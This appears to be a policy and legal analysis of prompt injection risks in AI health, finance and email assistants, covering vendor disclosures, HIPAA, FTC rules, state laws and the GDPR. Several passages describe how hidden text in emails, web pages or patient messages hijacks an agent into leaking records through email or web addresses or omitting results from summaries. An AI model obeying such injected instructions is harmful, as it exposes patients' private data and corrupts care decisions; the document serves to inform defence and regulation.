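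OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it. In June it extended the mode to personal accounts and described it as an option for people who want a more conservative ChatGPT when working with sensitive information. Medical records are surely sensitive, but OpenAI does not mention Lockdown Mode on its health or finance help pages.

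### What the companies tell specialists

Companies publish far more about the risk for security professionals than for users. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared the documents three developers had released with their latest models. Anthropic reported attack success rates by type of task, for up to 200 attempts, and with safeguards on and off. OpenAI reported benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but did not break them down by type of task or number of attempts. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and reported improvements over earlier models, but did not give absolute rates.

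All three companies have since released newer models, and the comparison is out of date for at least OpenAI. OpenAI improved its reporting with GPT-5.6 by publishing average failure rates for indirect injection, but someone with a connected mailbox cannot learn from an average how well the model resists injections in email. Anthropic, a competitor of Google, published an absolute rate for a newer Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in its own system card.

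Microsoft and Meta have also written candidly about prompt injection for technical readers. Microsoft's FIDES paper counts successful attacks, and Meta's Rule of Two assumes that models cannot yet reliably detect them. But FIDES is a research system and the Rule of Two is design advice, so neither gives a failure rate for an assistant that the public uses.

Results can be detailed and still hard to compare. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic stopped reporting its results for direct injection because indirect attacks matter more to businesses, and that this makes it harder to compare one year with the next. Anthropic also retired the browser test, which had the same effect, because a test that no attack passes can't show further progress. Both reasons are good, but a company that chooses its own measures can also drop the unflattering ones. Developers would serve buyers better by running both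 the old and new tests on at least one model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5.

### The case for fuller warnings, and the case against

OpenAI's own reasoning is the main argument for telling users more. It introduced the risk labels because some people may be comfortable with these risks and, in its view, should be able to decide for themselves, especially when their private data is involved. In NIST's terms, this asks users to accept the residual risk, which they can't meaningfully do unless someone has told them what it is.

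A fuller warning could still be short. When a patient connects medical records, ChatGPT could explain that text in emails and web pages can trick it into sharing those records, that its safeguards stop most but not all attempts, and that disconnecting email lowers the risk. OpenAI has already said all of this elsewhere.

One objection to warning users is habituation: people stop noticing a warning after seeing it many times. Users can already let ChatGPT read their health records without asking each time, and people who have turned off those prompts might dismiss a security notice just as quickly. This is a good argument against repeating a warning in every chat, but a weaker one against explaining the risk once, when users connect their data. Only studies of users can show how many would understand that explanation.

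Another objection is that numbers mislead. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. On a harder test in 2026, the strongest safeguards from that November barely helped. A patient who had seen the first result would have greatly overestimated the protection. This is a reason not to give patients a bare percentage, but Anthropic could still have told them that attacks sometimes succeed, which was true on both tests.

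Companies might also worry about helping attackers. Publishing attack success rates for each type of task shows where a product is weakest, and describing an exploit before fixing it would be reckless. A general warning doesn't help attackers, since anyone who can write an injection already knows that injections exist. Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser assistant since the 2025 pilot. It says it wants to help customers make informed decisions and encourage other companies to invest in the problem.

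A warning could also overstate the danger, a concern that is harder to dismiss while published reports include no confirmed theft of a patient's medical records by prompt injection. An alarming notice could deter people with several overlapping conditions, who stand to gain the most from connecting their health data, even though they may never face an attack. Companies can address this by saying that known attacks are rare and that some would be hard to detect.

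None of these objections explains why OpenAI mentions prompt injection in its help page for ChatGPT agent but not in its health pages. Concerns about habituation or alarm would apply to both.

### Responsibility for what a hijacked agent does

Some companies also use these pages to state who is responsible for the consequences. Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that they remain responsible for all browser actions "performed on your behalf", including messages sent, purchases made and data accessed or modified. It makes no exception for attacks, but the wording can be read in two ways. If an attacker got Claude to forward a user's test results, the user could argue that Claude was acting on the attacker's behalf. Anthropic could answer that the user started the task and, against its advice, ran it on a page full of text written by strangers.

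OpenAI, by contrast, offers the features it labels "elevated risk" as optional, early-access features, without the standard representations and warranties (its formal promises about a service) that cover its generally available products. A patient who lets ChatGPT take all actions with Health therefore seems to give up some of those promises by changing one setting, and would learn this only from a note on the page about the labels. The note does not specify who pays if an attack succeeds, and it does not apply to the default setting, which has no label even though an attack could succeed there too.

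OpenAI tells users that they are responsible for their own financial decisions. This is a normal disclaimer for ordinary errors, since people can check a budget against their bank statements. It is harder to defend if hidden text has altered the advice, because the user would be responsible for a decision that an attacker had influenced, and the help page never mentions that this could happen.

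## What HIPAA requires when health organisations use agents

A patient who connects medical records to ChatGPT accepts OpenAI's terms, but a hospital that connects an agent to the same records must also comply with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law. HIPAA probably allows a hospital to use a system with a weakness nobody can fix, but only if it assesses the risk and reduces it to a reasonable level. If a record leaks, the hospital usually has to tell the patient and the government.

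### When an AI company comes under HIPAA

HIPAA directly binds organisations known as covered entities. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists them in *§ 160.102 Applicability* as health plans, clearinghouses (which convert billing data between formats) and providers that send health information electronically in certain transactions, such as insurance claims. Many of the same rules apply to their business associates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020) defines a business associate as anyone outside a covered entity's workforce who creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information on its behalf.

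Protected health information is, broadly, information held by these organisations that identifies a person and relates to their health, their care or payment for it. Even a request to move an appointment at a cancer clinic qualifies. A hospital that limited its agent to such requests would reduce the harm from a leak, but HIPAA would still apply.

Whether an AI company is a business associate under HIPAA depends on whom it is working for. If a hospital uses a model to read blood test results, the company that runs the model is a business associate. If the patient uploads the same results to a personal chatbot account, the company generally is not one, because it is working for the patient. An AI company hired by a hospital to run a records assistant for its patients would probably be a business associate, because the definition includes anyone who offers personal health records on a covered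 entity's behalf. The definition also covers subcontractors, so if a start-up sells the hospital an agent that sends patients' messages to Anthropic's model, both the start-up and Anthropic are business associates.

The hospital needs a written contract, called a business associate agreement, before either company handles its patients' data. The eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, known as the Security Rule, requires the contract to commit the company to follow the rule, bind its subcontractors to it and report any security incident it becomes aware of. "Security incident" includes attempts, so on a literal reading a company would have to report even hidden instructions that its model detected and did not follow. Companies are unlikely to report every attempt, but a hospital could cite this clause when it asks for data on attacks.

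### What the vendors' agreements leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all offer these agreements, but only for some business products and only for some features of those products.

| Company | Examples of what the agreement covers | Examples of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chat, web search, plugins, dots | Browser use and network access for Work in the cloud; tasks triggered by activity in a connected app |
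| Anthropic | Chat, web search, Cowork on a user's own computer after extra configuration | Data sent to other companies through connectors such as Gmail; Claude in Chrome; Cowork in the cloud |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat, Exchange email | Search queries that Copilot sends to Bing |

OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians and a regulated version of ChatGPT Enterprise among the eligible products. Features that aren't eligible are off by default, and administrators may enable them only for work that involves no patient data. A hospital therefore couldn't use OpenAI's ready-made trigger to start an agent whenever a patient writes. OpenAI also warns that its agreement with a hospital doesn't cover an outside service just because a covered feature connects to it. A hospital that connects a mailbox containing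 patients' data needs a separate agreement with the email provider.

In these products, web search uses OpenAI's own index and sends no queries to outside search companies. Like the stored pages in Lockdown Mode, this should make it harder to steal data the way ShadowLeak did.

OpenAI was stricter in March with customers of its ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise. Its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) barred them from using agent mode or the Atlas browser with patient data and recommended turning off connectors. It made the customer "solely liable" for any HIPAA breach that resulted from leaving the listed features on. The guide also excludes the Free, Plus, Pro and Business versions of ChatGPT, so a doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a personal account does so without an agreement.

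At Anthropic, the main account owner accepts the agreement with a click. Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* says that customers cannot modify this version of the agreement or reverse the change in their settings. A hospital that wants the right to test the product, or advance notice of new defaults, would need a separate contract. The agreement covers a mode in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, skips permission requests. Anthropic says "covered" means only that the agreement applies, and that the customer must decide whether to allow the mode. Coverage is therefore not evidence that a feature resists prompt injection.

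Microsoft includes its agreement by default for customers bound by HIPAA, but signing it does not by itself make a customer compliant, according to Microsoft's *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA)*. The main gap is web search. Copilot turns a user's prompt into a short query for Bing, and Microsoft says HIPAA compliance does not extend to these queries. Microsoft removes details that identify the user and the employer, but a query can draw on an open document and could therefore include a patient's name or diagnosis. Web search is on by default for most customers, though administrators can switch it off. Microsoft also tells customers to check the terms of each agent they use within Copilot.

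These exclusions mostly concern data that goes to another company or leaves through the open web. A hospital can follow them all and still give an agent all three parts of Willison's trifecta. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, for example, an agent could read patients' files and strangers' web pages, and send email through a plugin, without using any excluded feature.

### Whether a hospital may accept a weakness nobody can fix

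On a first reading, the Security Rule seems to forbid health organisations from using agents that are open to prompt injection. Section 164.306 requires covered entities and business associates to "ensure" the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all the electronic health information they hold, and to protect it against any reasonably anticipated threat. A hospital cannot ensure this while using such an agent, and it can hardly claim the threat was unforeseeable when vendors have publicly warned about it.

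But the same rule describes how to meet this duty, and its method assumes that some risk will remain. Section 164.308(a)(1) requires a risk analysis, meaning an "accurate and thorough" assessment of threats to the data. It then requires security measures that reduce the risks "to a reasonable and appropriate level". In choosing them, the organisation must consider:

- its size, complexity and capabilities
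- its technical infrastructure
- the cost of the measures
- the probability and criticality of the risks.

"Ensure" is better read as allowing a hospital to accept a weakness nobody can fix, as long as it has taken the reasonable measures available. If it meant "guarantee", there would be no point in weighing any of this, and no hospital could lawfully use email. One reasonable measure is the restriction in the earlier message-sorting example, which lets the agent open only the sender's record. Without it, the hospital would struggle to call the remaining risk reasonable.

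It is less clear whether the hospital may count the agent's usefulness in its favour, because none of the four factors mentions a system's benefits. The hospital could argue that giving up the agent is a cost of a security measure. A critic could reply that the agent is optional, so the cheapest way to protect patients is not to install it. The hospital has the better argument, because electronic records were once optional too and the rule has never required hospitals to return to paper. But the argument works only if the hospital can show that the agent has a benefit, and vendors' demand figures are not evidence of one.

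The rule's more specific requirements barely apply to prompt injection. One covers malicious software, which the rule defines as software designed to damage or disrupt a system. An email with instructions in plain English hardly fits that definition. This requirement is also "addressable", so an organisation can decline it if it documents why the measure would not be reasonable and appropriate, and adopts an equivalent one where reasonable. Risk analysis and risk management are "required", so an organisation must do both.

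The Security Rule covers integrity as well as confidentiality, so a hospital has to protect records from improper changes. An attack that alters a patient's medication list clearly falls under this duty. The duty is harder to apply when an attack leaves the record intact but makes an agent omit an abnormal result from a summary.

Under the rule, organisations must keep required documents for six years and review them when circumstances change. A hospital could record much of this information in its risk register, including which records the agent can open, how text from strangers reaches it, and why the hospital rejected stronger safeguards. The rule also requires a new evaluation after operational changes that affect security, which would probably include adopting a new model or loosening a default permission.

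### Access, the minimum necessary and logs

The Security Rule allows only people "or software programs" with access rights to reach electronic health information, so a hospital has to decide what its agent may open, as it would for a new employee. The rule also requires each user to have a unique identity. If the agent works through a nurse's login, nobody can later tell whether the nurse or the agent opened a record.

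A hijacked agent still passes this check, so how much it can leak depends on which records the hospital lets it open. The minimum necessary rule, in section 164.502(b) of HIPAA's Privacy Rule, requires reasonable efforts to limit the use and disclosure of health information to what a task needs. It exempts disclosures to health providers and requests by them for treatment, but the exemption does not mention a hospital's internal uses. An agent that answers one patient at a time rarely needs everyone's records, so the hospital would find it hard to justify giving it access to all of them.

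Hospitals must also record activity in systems that hold patients' data and regularly review those records. A hijacked agent's activity can look normal in an ordinary log, but if the log also recorded which message the agent was handling, a reviewer could see that a message from one patient had led it to open another's file. The hospital may have to store such logs itself. For the HIPAA versions of Claude Code and Cowork that run on a user's computer, Anthropic makes sessions available through its compliance interface for up to 30 days, so a hospital that discovered a leak after that could not retrieve the sessions there.

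### What enforcement cases suggest

The Office for Civil Rights at the US health department (HHS) enforces HIPAA and often accuses organisations of failing to do a proper risk analysis. The insurer Anthem paid $16 million in 2018 after attackers got in through phishing emails and stole data on almost 79 million people. The office alleged, among other failings, that Anthem had not analysed risks across the whole company. In 2024 the office began an initiative focused on missing risk analyses, starting with a $90,000 settlement with an Oklahoma ambulance service. Both cases were settled, so no court tested the allegations.

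A risk analysis does not always protect an organisation. M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had identified unencrypted devices as a high risk before a laptop and two USB drives holding patients' data went missing. HHS imposed a penalty of about $4.3 million. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the penalty, partly because the rule required a mechanism to encrypt data but did not require that mechanism to protect every device.

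The ruling helps a hospital argue that an imperfect safeguard can be lawful, though it binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The case also shows that HHS will pursue an organisation that recorded a risk and was slow to act on it. None of these cases involved AI, but a hospital that rates prompt injection as a high risk in its analysis and then gives its agent access to every patient's record would be in a similar position.

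### When an agent sends a record to a stranger

Suppose a hospital's agent reads a patient portal message containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them, opens the record of another patient, Ruth, and emails her name, date of birth and HIV test result to an outside address.

The eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* defines a breach as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information in a way that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. The attacker acquired the record, which is enough under this definition. It would therefore probably not help the hospital to argue that it disclosed nothing because an attacker tricked its software. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument about stolen devices, holding that disclosure requires an affirmative act, but here the hospital's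 own agent sent the email.

The rule has three exceptions: good-faith mistakes by people working under the hospital's authority, accidental disclosures between authorised people in the same organisation, and disclosures to recipients who could not have kept the information. The first applies only if the information goes no further, and none of the three covers an email to a thief. Encryption on the hospital's servers doesn't help either, because the agent sent a readable copy.

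The law then presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital's assessment must consider at least four factors. The table applies them to Ruth's case and to a version in which the hospital's mail filter stops the message.

| Factor | The attacker receives the email | The filter stops the email |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the information | Her name and a sensitive diagnosis | The same |
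| Who received it | An unknown person who set out to steal it | Nobody outside the hospital |
| Whether anyone acquired or viewed it | Almost certainly | The filter's log shows that it never left |
| How far the hospital has reduced the risk | It cannot recall the email | It can delete the blocked copy |
| Likely result | The hospital must notify Ruth | The hospital can probably show a low probability of compromise |

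The hospital bears the burden of proof, which matters most when the evidence is incomplete. If the agent had leaked the record through a web address, as in ShadowLeak, the AI company might hold the only log of the request. A hospital that knew about the leak but could not get the log would have little evidence to rebut the presumption of a breach, and would have to notify Ruth.

If the AI company discovers the leak first, the notices go out as follows.

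| Who notifies | Whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | The hospital | 60 days after the company discovers the breach |
| The hospital | Ruth | 60 days after the hospital discovers it |
| The hospital | HHS | With the patients' notices if the breach affects 500 or more people; otherwise within 60 days of the end of the calendar year |
| The hospital | Prominent local media, if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state | 60 days after the hospital discovers it |

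The company and the hospital must each act "without unreasonable delay", with 60 days as the outer limit, but the two periods can run one after the other. If the AI agent sends the email on 1 March and the company notices on 10 March, the company has until 9 May to tell the hospital. The hospital then has until 8 July to tell Ruth, more than four months after the leak. If the company is legally the hospital's agent (someone who acts on its behalf), the company's knowledge counts as the hospital's, and the hospital must tell Ruth by 9 May. A hospital can avoid the question of whether the company is its agent by writing a much shorter deadline into the contract, if the company agrees.

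A breach also counts as discovered once the organisation would have known about it through "reasonable diligence". If the hospital's logs recorded on 2 March that the agent had opened Ruth's record while handling someone else's message, HHS could argue that the 60 days to notify began that day, even if nobody had checked the logs.

The notice to Ruth must briefly describe, in plain language, what happened, what information was involved and how she can protect herself. Nobody might have told her before that text in a stranger's message can control the hospital's software.

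These duties apply only when health information is misused. If hidden text had merely made the agent rank Ruth's urgent message as routine, HIPAA's breach rules would probably not require the hospital to tell her, even if the delay had harmed her.

### The stalled update to the Security Rule

On 6 January 2025 HHS published a proposal for extensive changes to the Security Rule. It would make most addressable measures mandatory and require a written technology inventory and yearly penetration tests. It would also set deadlines for installing security patches. If a flaw has no patch, the organisation would instead have to document the problem and compensate with other controls, which is close to what the present rule implies for prompt injection.

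In the text accompanying the proposal, HHS said it expected organisations' risk analyses to cover AI tools that handle patients' data. That includes agents, but it does not settle how much risk from prompt injection a hospital may accept.

The proposal is not yet law. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government reclassified it in July 2026 as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are only projections. HHS also has nearly 5,000 comments to consider, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

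Earlier HIPAA changes have also taken a long time. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that HHS proposed one set of amendments in July 2010 and finalised it in January 2013. Another proposal, from the end of the first Trump administration, made no progress during Joe Biden's presidency and began to advance again in 2026. The Security Rule proposal could also advance after a long delay, but a hospital choosing an agent now has to follow the existing rule, most of which dates from 2003.

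## What law applies outside HIPAA

If Ruth, the patient in the hospital example, had connected her own records to ChatGPT and an attacker had stolen them from there, HIPAA would not require anyone to tell her. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a breach rule for health apps that probably would. That rule is stricter than HIPAA's in some respects. Bank data and email have patchier protection.

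### How a medical record leaves HIPAA

HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their records, and they can have a hospital send an electronic copy straight to an app. Under HHS guidance, a hospital that can readily produce the record in the app's format generally cannot refuse to send it because it distrusts the app, even if the app stores data unencrypted. Once the copy reaches an app that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, HIPAA no longer applies to that copy, and the hospital is not liable if the app later leaks it. The hospital could be liable only if it, or someone acting on its behalf, provided the app.

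Health in ChatGPT is a consumer product that falls outside HIPAA. OpenAI states that it is not meant for covered entities and does not come with a business associate agreement. After the transfer, Ruth depends largely on OpenAI's privacy notice, which the company can change by posting a new version. OpenAI says only that it "may" give users additional notice of material changes.

A hospital has to analyse the risk of prompt injection before its own agent opens Ruth's record, but if she asks, it must send the same record to a consumer assistant with the same weakness. There is a good reason for this, since a hospital that could veto apps could stop patients from taking their data elsewhere. But patients are protected only if some other law covers the data once the assistant has it.

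### The objection from privacy groups, and the companies' answer

Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, calls this loss of protection dangerous in The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*. The hospital's copy stays under HIPAA, but a thief could steal the same data from the copy outside it. Geoghegan also warned in January that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time. By November, OpenAI had dropped its promise not to train on any conversation that uses connected records.

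In the same article, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the separation between health data and memories from other chats had to be "airtight", but OpenAI removed it in July. Crawford also wanted to know how the company would respond when police asked for someone's reproductive health data. Courts can also order disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* notes that news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright obtained millions of ChatGPT logs, including temporary chats that OpenAI was meant to delete after 30 days.

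The FTC has acted against health apps that gave users' data to advertising companies. EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) therefore goes too far when it repeats another outlet's claim that a hospital cannot sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, while OpenAI faces no such federal constraint. But the FTC's cases relied heavily on broken privacy promises, so a company that openly asked for permission to sell data would be harder to pursue.

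OpenAI says users choose which accounts to connect and can disconnect them at any time. It adds extra encryption, does not sell personal data, and does not use the synced records themselves to train its foundation models or target advertisements. When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days.

These promises mainly limit what OpenAI intentionally does with the data. Of these, deletion helps most against prompt injection, but anything from the record that has already appeared in a chat stays there until the user deletes the chat.

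The companies also rely on consent. The company b.well, which supplies OpenAI's connection to medical records, writes in *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* that informed consent starts with clear information about data use. It adds that the FTC's powers and many state laws require such information. By that standard, patients have not consented to a risk if no one told them about it.

### Whether a leak caused by prompt injection is a reportable breach

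The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) covers companies outside HIPAA that offer "personal health records". These records must contain identifiable health information, be technically able to draw on more than one source, and be managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for the individual. One of the FTC's examples is a health advice website that combines what users type with their location. Health in ChatGPT combines hospital records, phone data and users' own messages, so it very probably qualifies, although the FTC decides case by case.

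Suppose a hidden instruction in an email causes ChatGPT to put a user's HIV test result into a web address and open that address. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule defines a breach as the acquisition of unsecured health information in a personal health record without the individual's authorization.

| Part of the definition | Ruth's case | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Health information in a personal health record | A test result synced from her hospital | Firm if the product qualifies |
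| Unsecured | OpenAI encrypts its stored copy, but the attacker receives readable text | Firm |
| Acquisition | The attacker's server records the address | Firm |
| Without her authorization | She connected the record but never agreed to send it to a stranger | Probable, but an inference from the rule's wording |

OpenAI could argue only weakly that Ruth had authorized ChatGPT to use her records and act for her. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC counts a use of data as authorized only if it fits the company's disclosures and the consumer's reasonable expectations, and no patient expects an assistant to send a diagnosis to a thief. The FTC also rejects consent buried in a long privacy policy.

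The case is harder if Ruth approves a confirmation prompt that shows the attacker's address, believing it is her clinic's. She would have agreed to the message but not to its real recipient. The FTC's examples of authorized and unauthorized sharing concern advertisers, service providers and public health agencies, so they don't settle whether sharing is authorized when an attacker deceives the user or the assistant.

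Careful engineering would not excuse OpenAI from telling her. Some companies and trade groups asked for a safe harbour for businesses with recognised security measures and for exceptions for accidental disclosure, but the FTC refused both. The FTC also presumes that anyone who gained unauthorised access to data acquired it, unless the company has reliable evidence otherwise. HIPAA is more lenient because it has three exceptions and a low-probability test.

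OpenAI would have to notify Ruth without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affected at least 500 people, it would have to notify the FTC at the same time. If 500 or more of them lived in one state, it would also have to notify the local media. For smaller breaches, it could send the FTC a log once a year. The notice must identify or describe whoever obtained the data, if the company knows who did. If a start-up's health app ran on Anthropic's model and Anthropic discovered the leak, Anthropic would have to tell the start-up, which would then tell the users.

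The 60 days start when the company knows, or reasonably should know, about the breach. After a researcher reports a working exploit, the FTC could argue that a company with records of its agents' activity should have searched them for earlier victims. This reading is not settled law, but if the FTC adopted it, a company would risk violating the rule by patching a flaw like ShadowLeak in a health product without checking whether anyone had exploited it.

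The rule has two important gaps. First, it protects information "in a personal health record", which may not include a diagnosis that an attacker finds in a clinic's email in Gmail. OpenAI made this boundary less clear when it let ordinary chats use health records, though the FTC treats information derived from health data as covered. Second, the rule probably doesn't require a breach report when an attacker corrupts ChatGPT's advice, for example by making it leave an abnormal result out of a summary, because the attacker acquires no information.

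Congress wrote the core definition of a breach in 2009, so the FTC cannot repeal it. The rule's reach over health apps is less secure because it depends more on a 2021 FTC policy statement and the 2024 amendments, which the commissioners passed three to two, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand Scope*. When it adopted the amendments, the FTC had brought two cases under the rule. GoodRx, which sells prescription discounts, paid $1.5 million, and the maker of Premom, an ovulation tracker, paid $100,000. Both cases concerned data the companies had passed to firms such as Google, and both ended in settlements, so neither tested the FTC's reading of the rule in court.

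### Whether calling a feature "secure" is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in almost every industry. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

In its January launch post, OpenAI described the health connections under the heading "Securely connecting your information" and called b.well the "largest and most secure" network of its kind. Read narrowly, the heading refers to how data travels from a hospital to OpenAI, and prompt injection does not make that description false. A patient could also take it to mean that the records would be safe from strangers after they arrived, which OpenAI could not guarantee.

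OpenAI had a reasonable defence for the January product, because it kept medical records away from email. The same heading would be harder to defend on today's product. OpenAI now words its promises more carefully, writing that safeguards "help check" whether sharing matches the user's request. A case against that wording would have to rely on OpenAI not mentioning that hidden text can cause the sharing.

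The frank accounts of prompt injection that OpenAI has published elsewhere would probably not excuse a misleading claim on a health page, because the FTC judges the impression a reader gets from the claim itself and does not expect consumers to look for corrections. OpenAI would also find it harder to present the omission as an oversight because it knows about the weakness.

Still, the FTC has brought clearer cases. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption that it did not provide, a specific claim that engineers could check. "Secure" is vaguer, and few people think it means invulnerable. A company that said its assistant "cannot share your records without your approval" would run a much greater risk of FTC action.

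The ban on unfair practices could apply even if everything the company said was true. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A leaked diagnosis is probably a substantial injury. Patients cannot see the hidden text used in a prompt injection. A company might argue that they could have avoided the harm by not connecting their email, but that argument works only if someone had warned them of the danger.

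This test explicitly weighs benefits, unlike the four factors in HIPAA's Security Rule. A company could cite patients whom the assistant helped understand a complicated illness. The FTC could answer that those patients would get nearly the same benefit if the assistant kept health records out of chats in which it had read email. The FTC would have a stronger case faulting the company for omitting that available safeguard than for a flaw nobody can fix. Even if the FTC won, it generally could not fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, whereas violations of the breach rule carry civil penalties.

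### State health privacy laws

Washington and Nevada have laws covering health data that HIPAA does not, and OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of the information in Health may fall under both laws. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent before it collects or shares someone's health data, except as needed to provide a product or service the person requested. Nothing Ruth requested required sending her test result to an attacker. OpenAI could reply that it did not "share" the result, because the attacker stole it.

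The act also requires security practices that meet a reasonable standard of care within the company's industry. That standard is hard to apply to prompt injection because every AI company's products have the same underlying weakness. A plaintiff could instead point to differences in design, such as the barrier Microsoft has kept around Copilot Health.

Washington residents can sue over violations, but they must show an injury to their business or property. Someone who lost a job over a leaked diagnosis might succeed, while distress alone would not be enough. In Nevada, only the state can enforce the law.

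California makes it easier for victims to get compensation. If a company fails to maintain reasonable security and a thief obtains unencrypted medical information as a result, each affected Californian can claim roughly $100 to $800 without proving a financial loss. A leak affecting 10,000 Californians could cost the company between $1 million and $8 million. Whether launching a connector with a known, unfixable weakness counts as a failure to maintain reasonable security is still an open question.

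The law firm Epstein Becker Green lists Section 5, the FTC's breach rule and California's privacy law among the protections that "may" apply to consumer health assistants. It describes the companies' own safeguards as voluntary and contractual. That is fair for the particular safeguards OpenAI chose, but Washington and California require reasonable security regardless of a company's terms.

### Bank data

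The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act is the main federal privacy law for financial institutions. The FTC's Safeguards Rule under this law requires lenders, payment firms and other non-bank financial institutions to have a written security programme, assess their risks and oversee their service providers. Since 2024 they have also had to tell the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired the unencrypted information of at least 500 customers without those customers' authorization. The rule does not require them to tell the customers. By the same reasoning as for health records, a leak caused by prompt injection would probably count as unauthorized acquisition.

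The rule covers an AI company if it is "significantly engaged" in financial activities, which include processing financial data and giving financial advice. Plaid, which supplies ChatGPT's bank connections, almost certainly is. OpenAI is a harder case. The rule covers a shop that issues its own credit card, but not one that merely lets customers run up a tab. OpenAI resembles the card issuer in that it offers personalised help with money to millions of people, but finance is a small part of its business.

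If the rule covers only Plaid, the data may lose the rule's protection when it reaches ChatGPT. Plaid's duty to oversee service providers would not clearly apply to OpenAI, which is Plaid's customer, not its supplier. In American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, the analyst Dylan Lerner says the connection may create no new security risk for banks but raises questions about what the model will "see, retain and consume". Plaid answered that it shares data only with consumers' consent and for approved purposes. OpenAI did not respond in time to the magazine's questions about how it stores and secures the data.

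The US open-banking rule would have largely closed this gap. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued it in October 2024 to give people a right to send their bank data to other companies. Any company receiving the data would have had to follow the Gramm-Leach-Bliley security standards, use the data only as reasonably necessary for the service requested, and renew the customer's permission every year. The annual renewal would have given companies a good opportunity to explain a risk that had changed since the customer connected the account.

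Banks challenged the rule in court, and the bureau decided to rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule during the rewrite. While that order is in effect, bank data inside an assistant is protected mainly by Section 5, state law and the company's own terms.

### Email

No US privacy law treats a mailbox as a special category the way HIPAA treats medical records. The Stored Communications Act makes it a crime to break into stored email, so an attacker who hijacks an assistant to read someone's messages probably commits an offence. The act also forbids email providers from "knowingly" revealing the contents of messages. If an attacker tricked an AI company's assistant into leaking a message, the company could say it didn't know about the leak, and it might not count as an email provider anyway.

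Every state requires companies to notify people of certain data breaches. These laws usually cover a name combined with exploitable data such as a Social Security number or bank login, and in many states medical information. Most would not cover a name and home address, which Radware extracted in its ShadowLeak demonstration. An attacker could therefore copy years of private correspondence that contained none of the listed items, and no one would have a duty to tell the victim.

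A mailbox also holds other people's information. A friend who emailed the user about a miscarriage did not agree to let an AI assistant read the message and has no contract with the company that makes the assistant.

### How the GDPR differs

OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK out of its first launch of ChatGPT Health, and Axios attributes this to the additional compliance measures those places require. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all personal data, so it still covers health records after they move from a hospital to an app.

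| Question | US consumer health assistant | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| When may a company process health data? | Mostly on its own terms, with consent rules in some states | Only under a listed exception, such as explicit consent |
| How secure must it be? | Reasonably secure, under state laws and FTC cases | Secure enough for the risk, given the state of the art and the cost |
| What if a high risk remains before launch? | No general duty to consult a regulator | The company must consult the data protection authority |
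| Does altering a record count as a breach? | Probably not under the FTC's rule | Yes |
| When must it tell the regulator? | Within 60 days if 500 or more people are affected | Within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| When must it tell the user? | Within 60 days | Without undue delay, if the risk to the user is high |

Like HIPAA, the GDPR does not forbid a company to accept a weakness nobody can fix. The main difference from US law is that the GDPR requires a company to assess the risks in writing before it processes health data on a large scale, and to show the regulator that assessment if it cannot reduce a high risk. OpenAI had no comparable duty when it gave ordinary chats access to medical records in the United States. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's breach rules by giving companies 96 hours to report instead of 72 and requiring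 reports only for high-risk breaches.

### Bills and federal policy in 2026

Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* in the House on 25 June, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version on 13 July. Both went to committee. The bill would extend protection to sensitive data collected through AI services, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026). A ban on selling data would address part of Geoghegan's objection, but not theft through a hijacked assistant.

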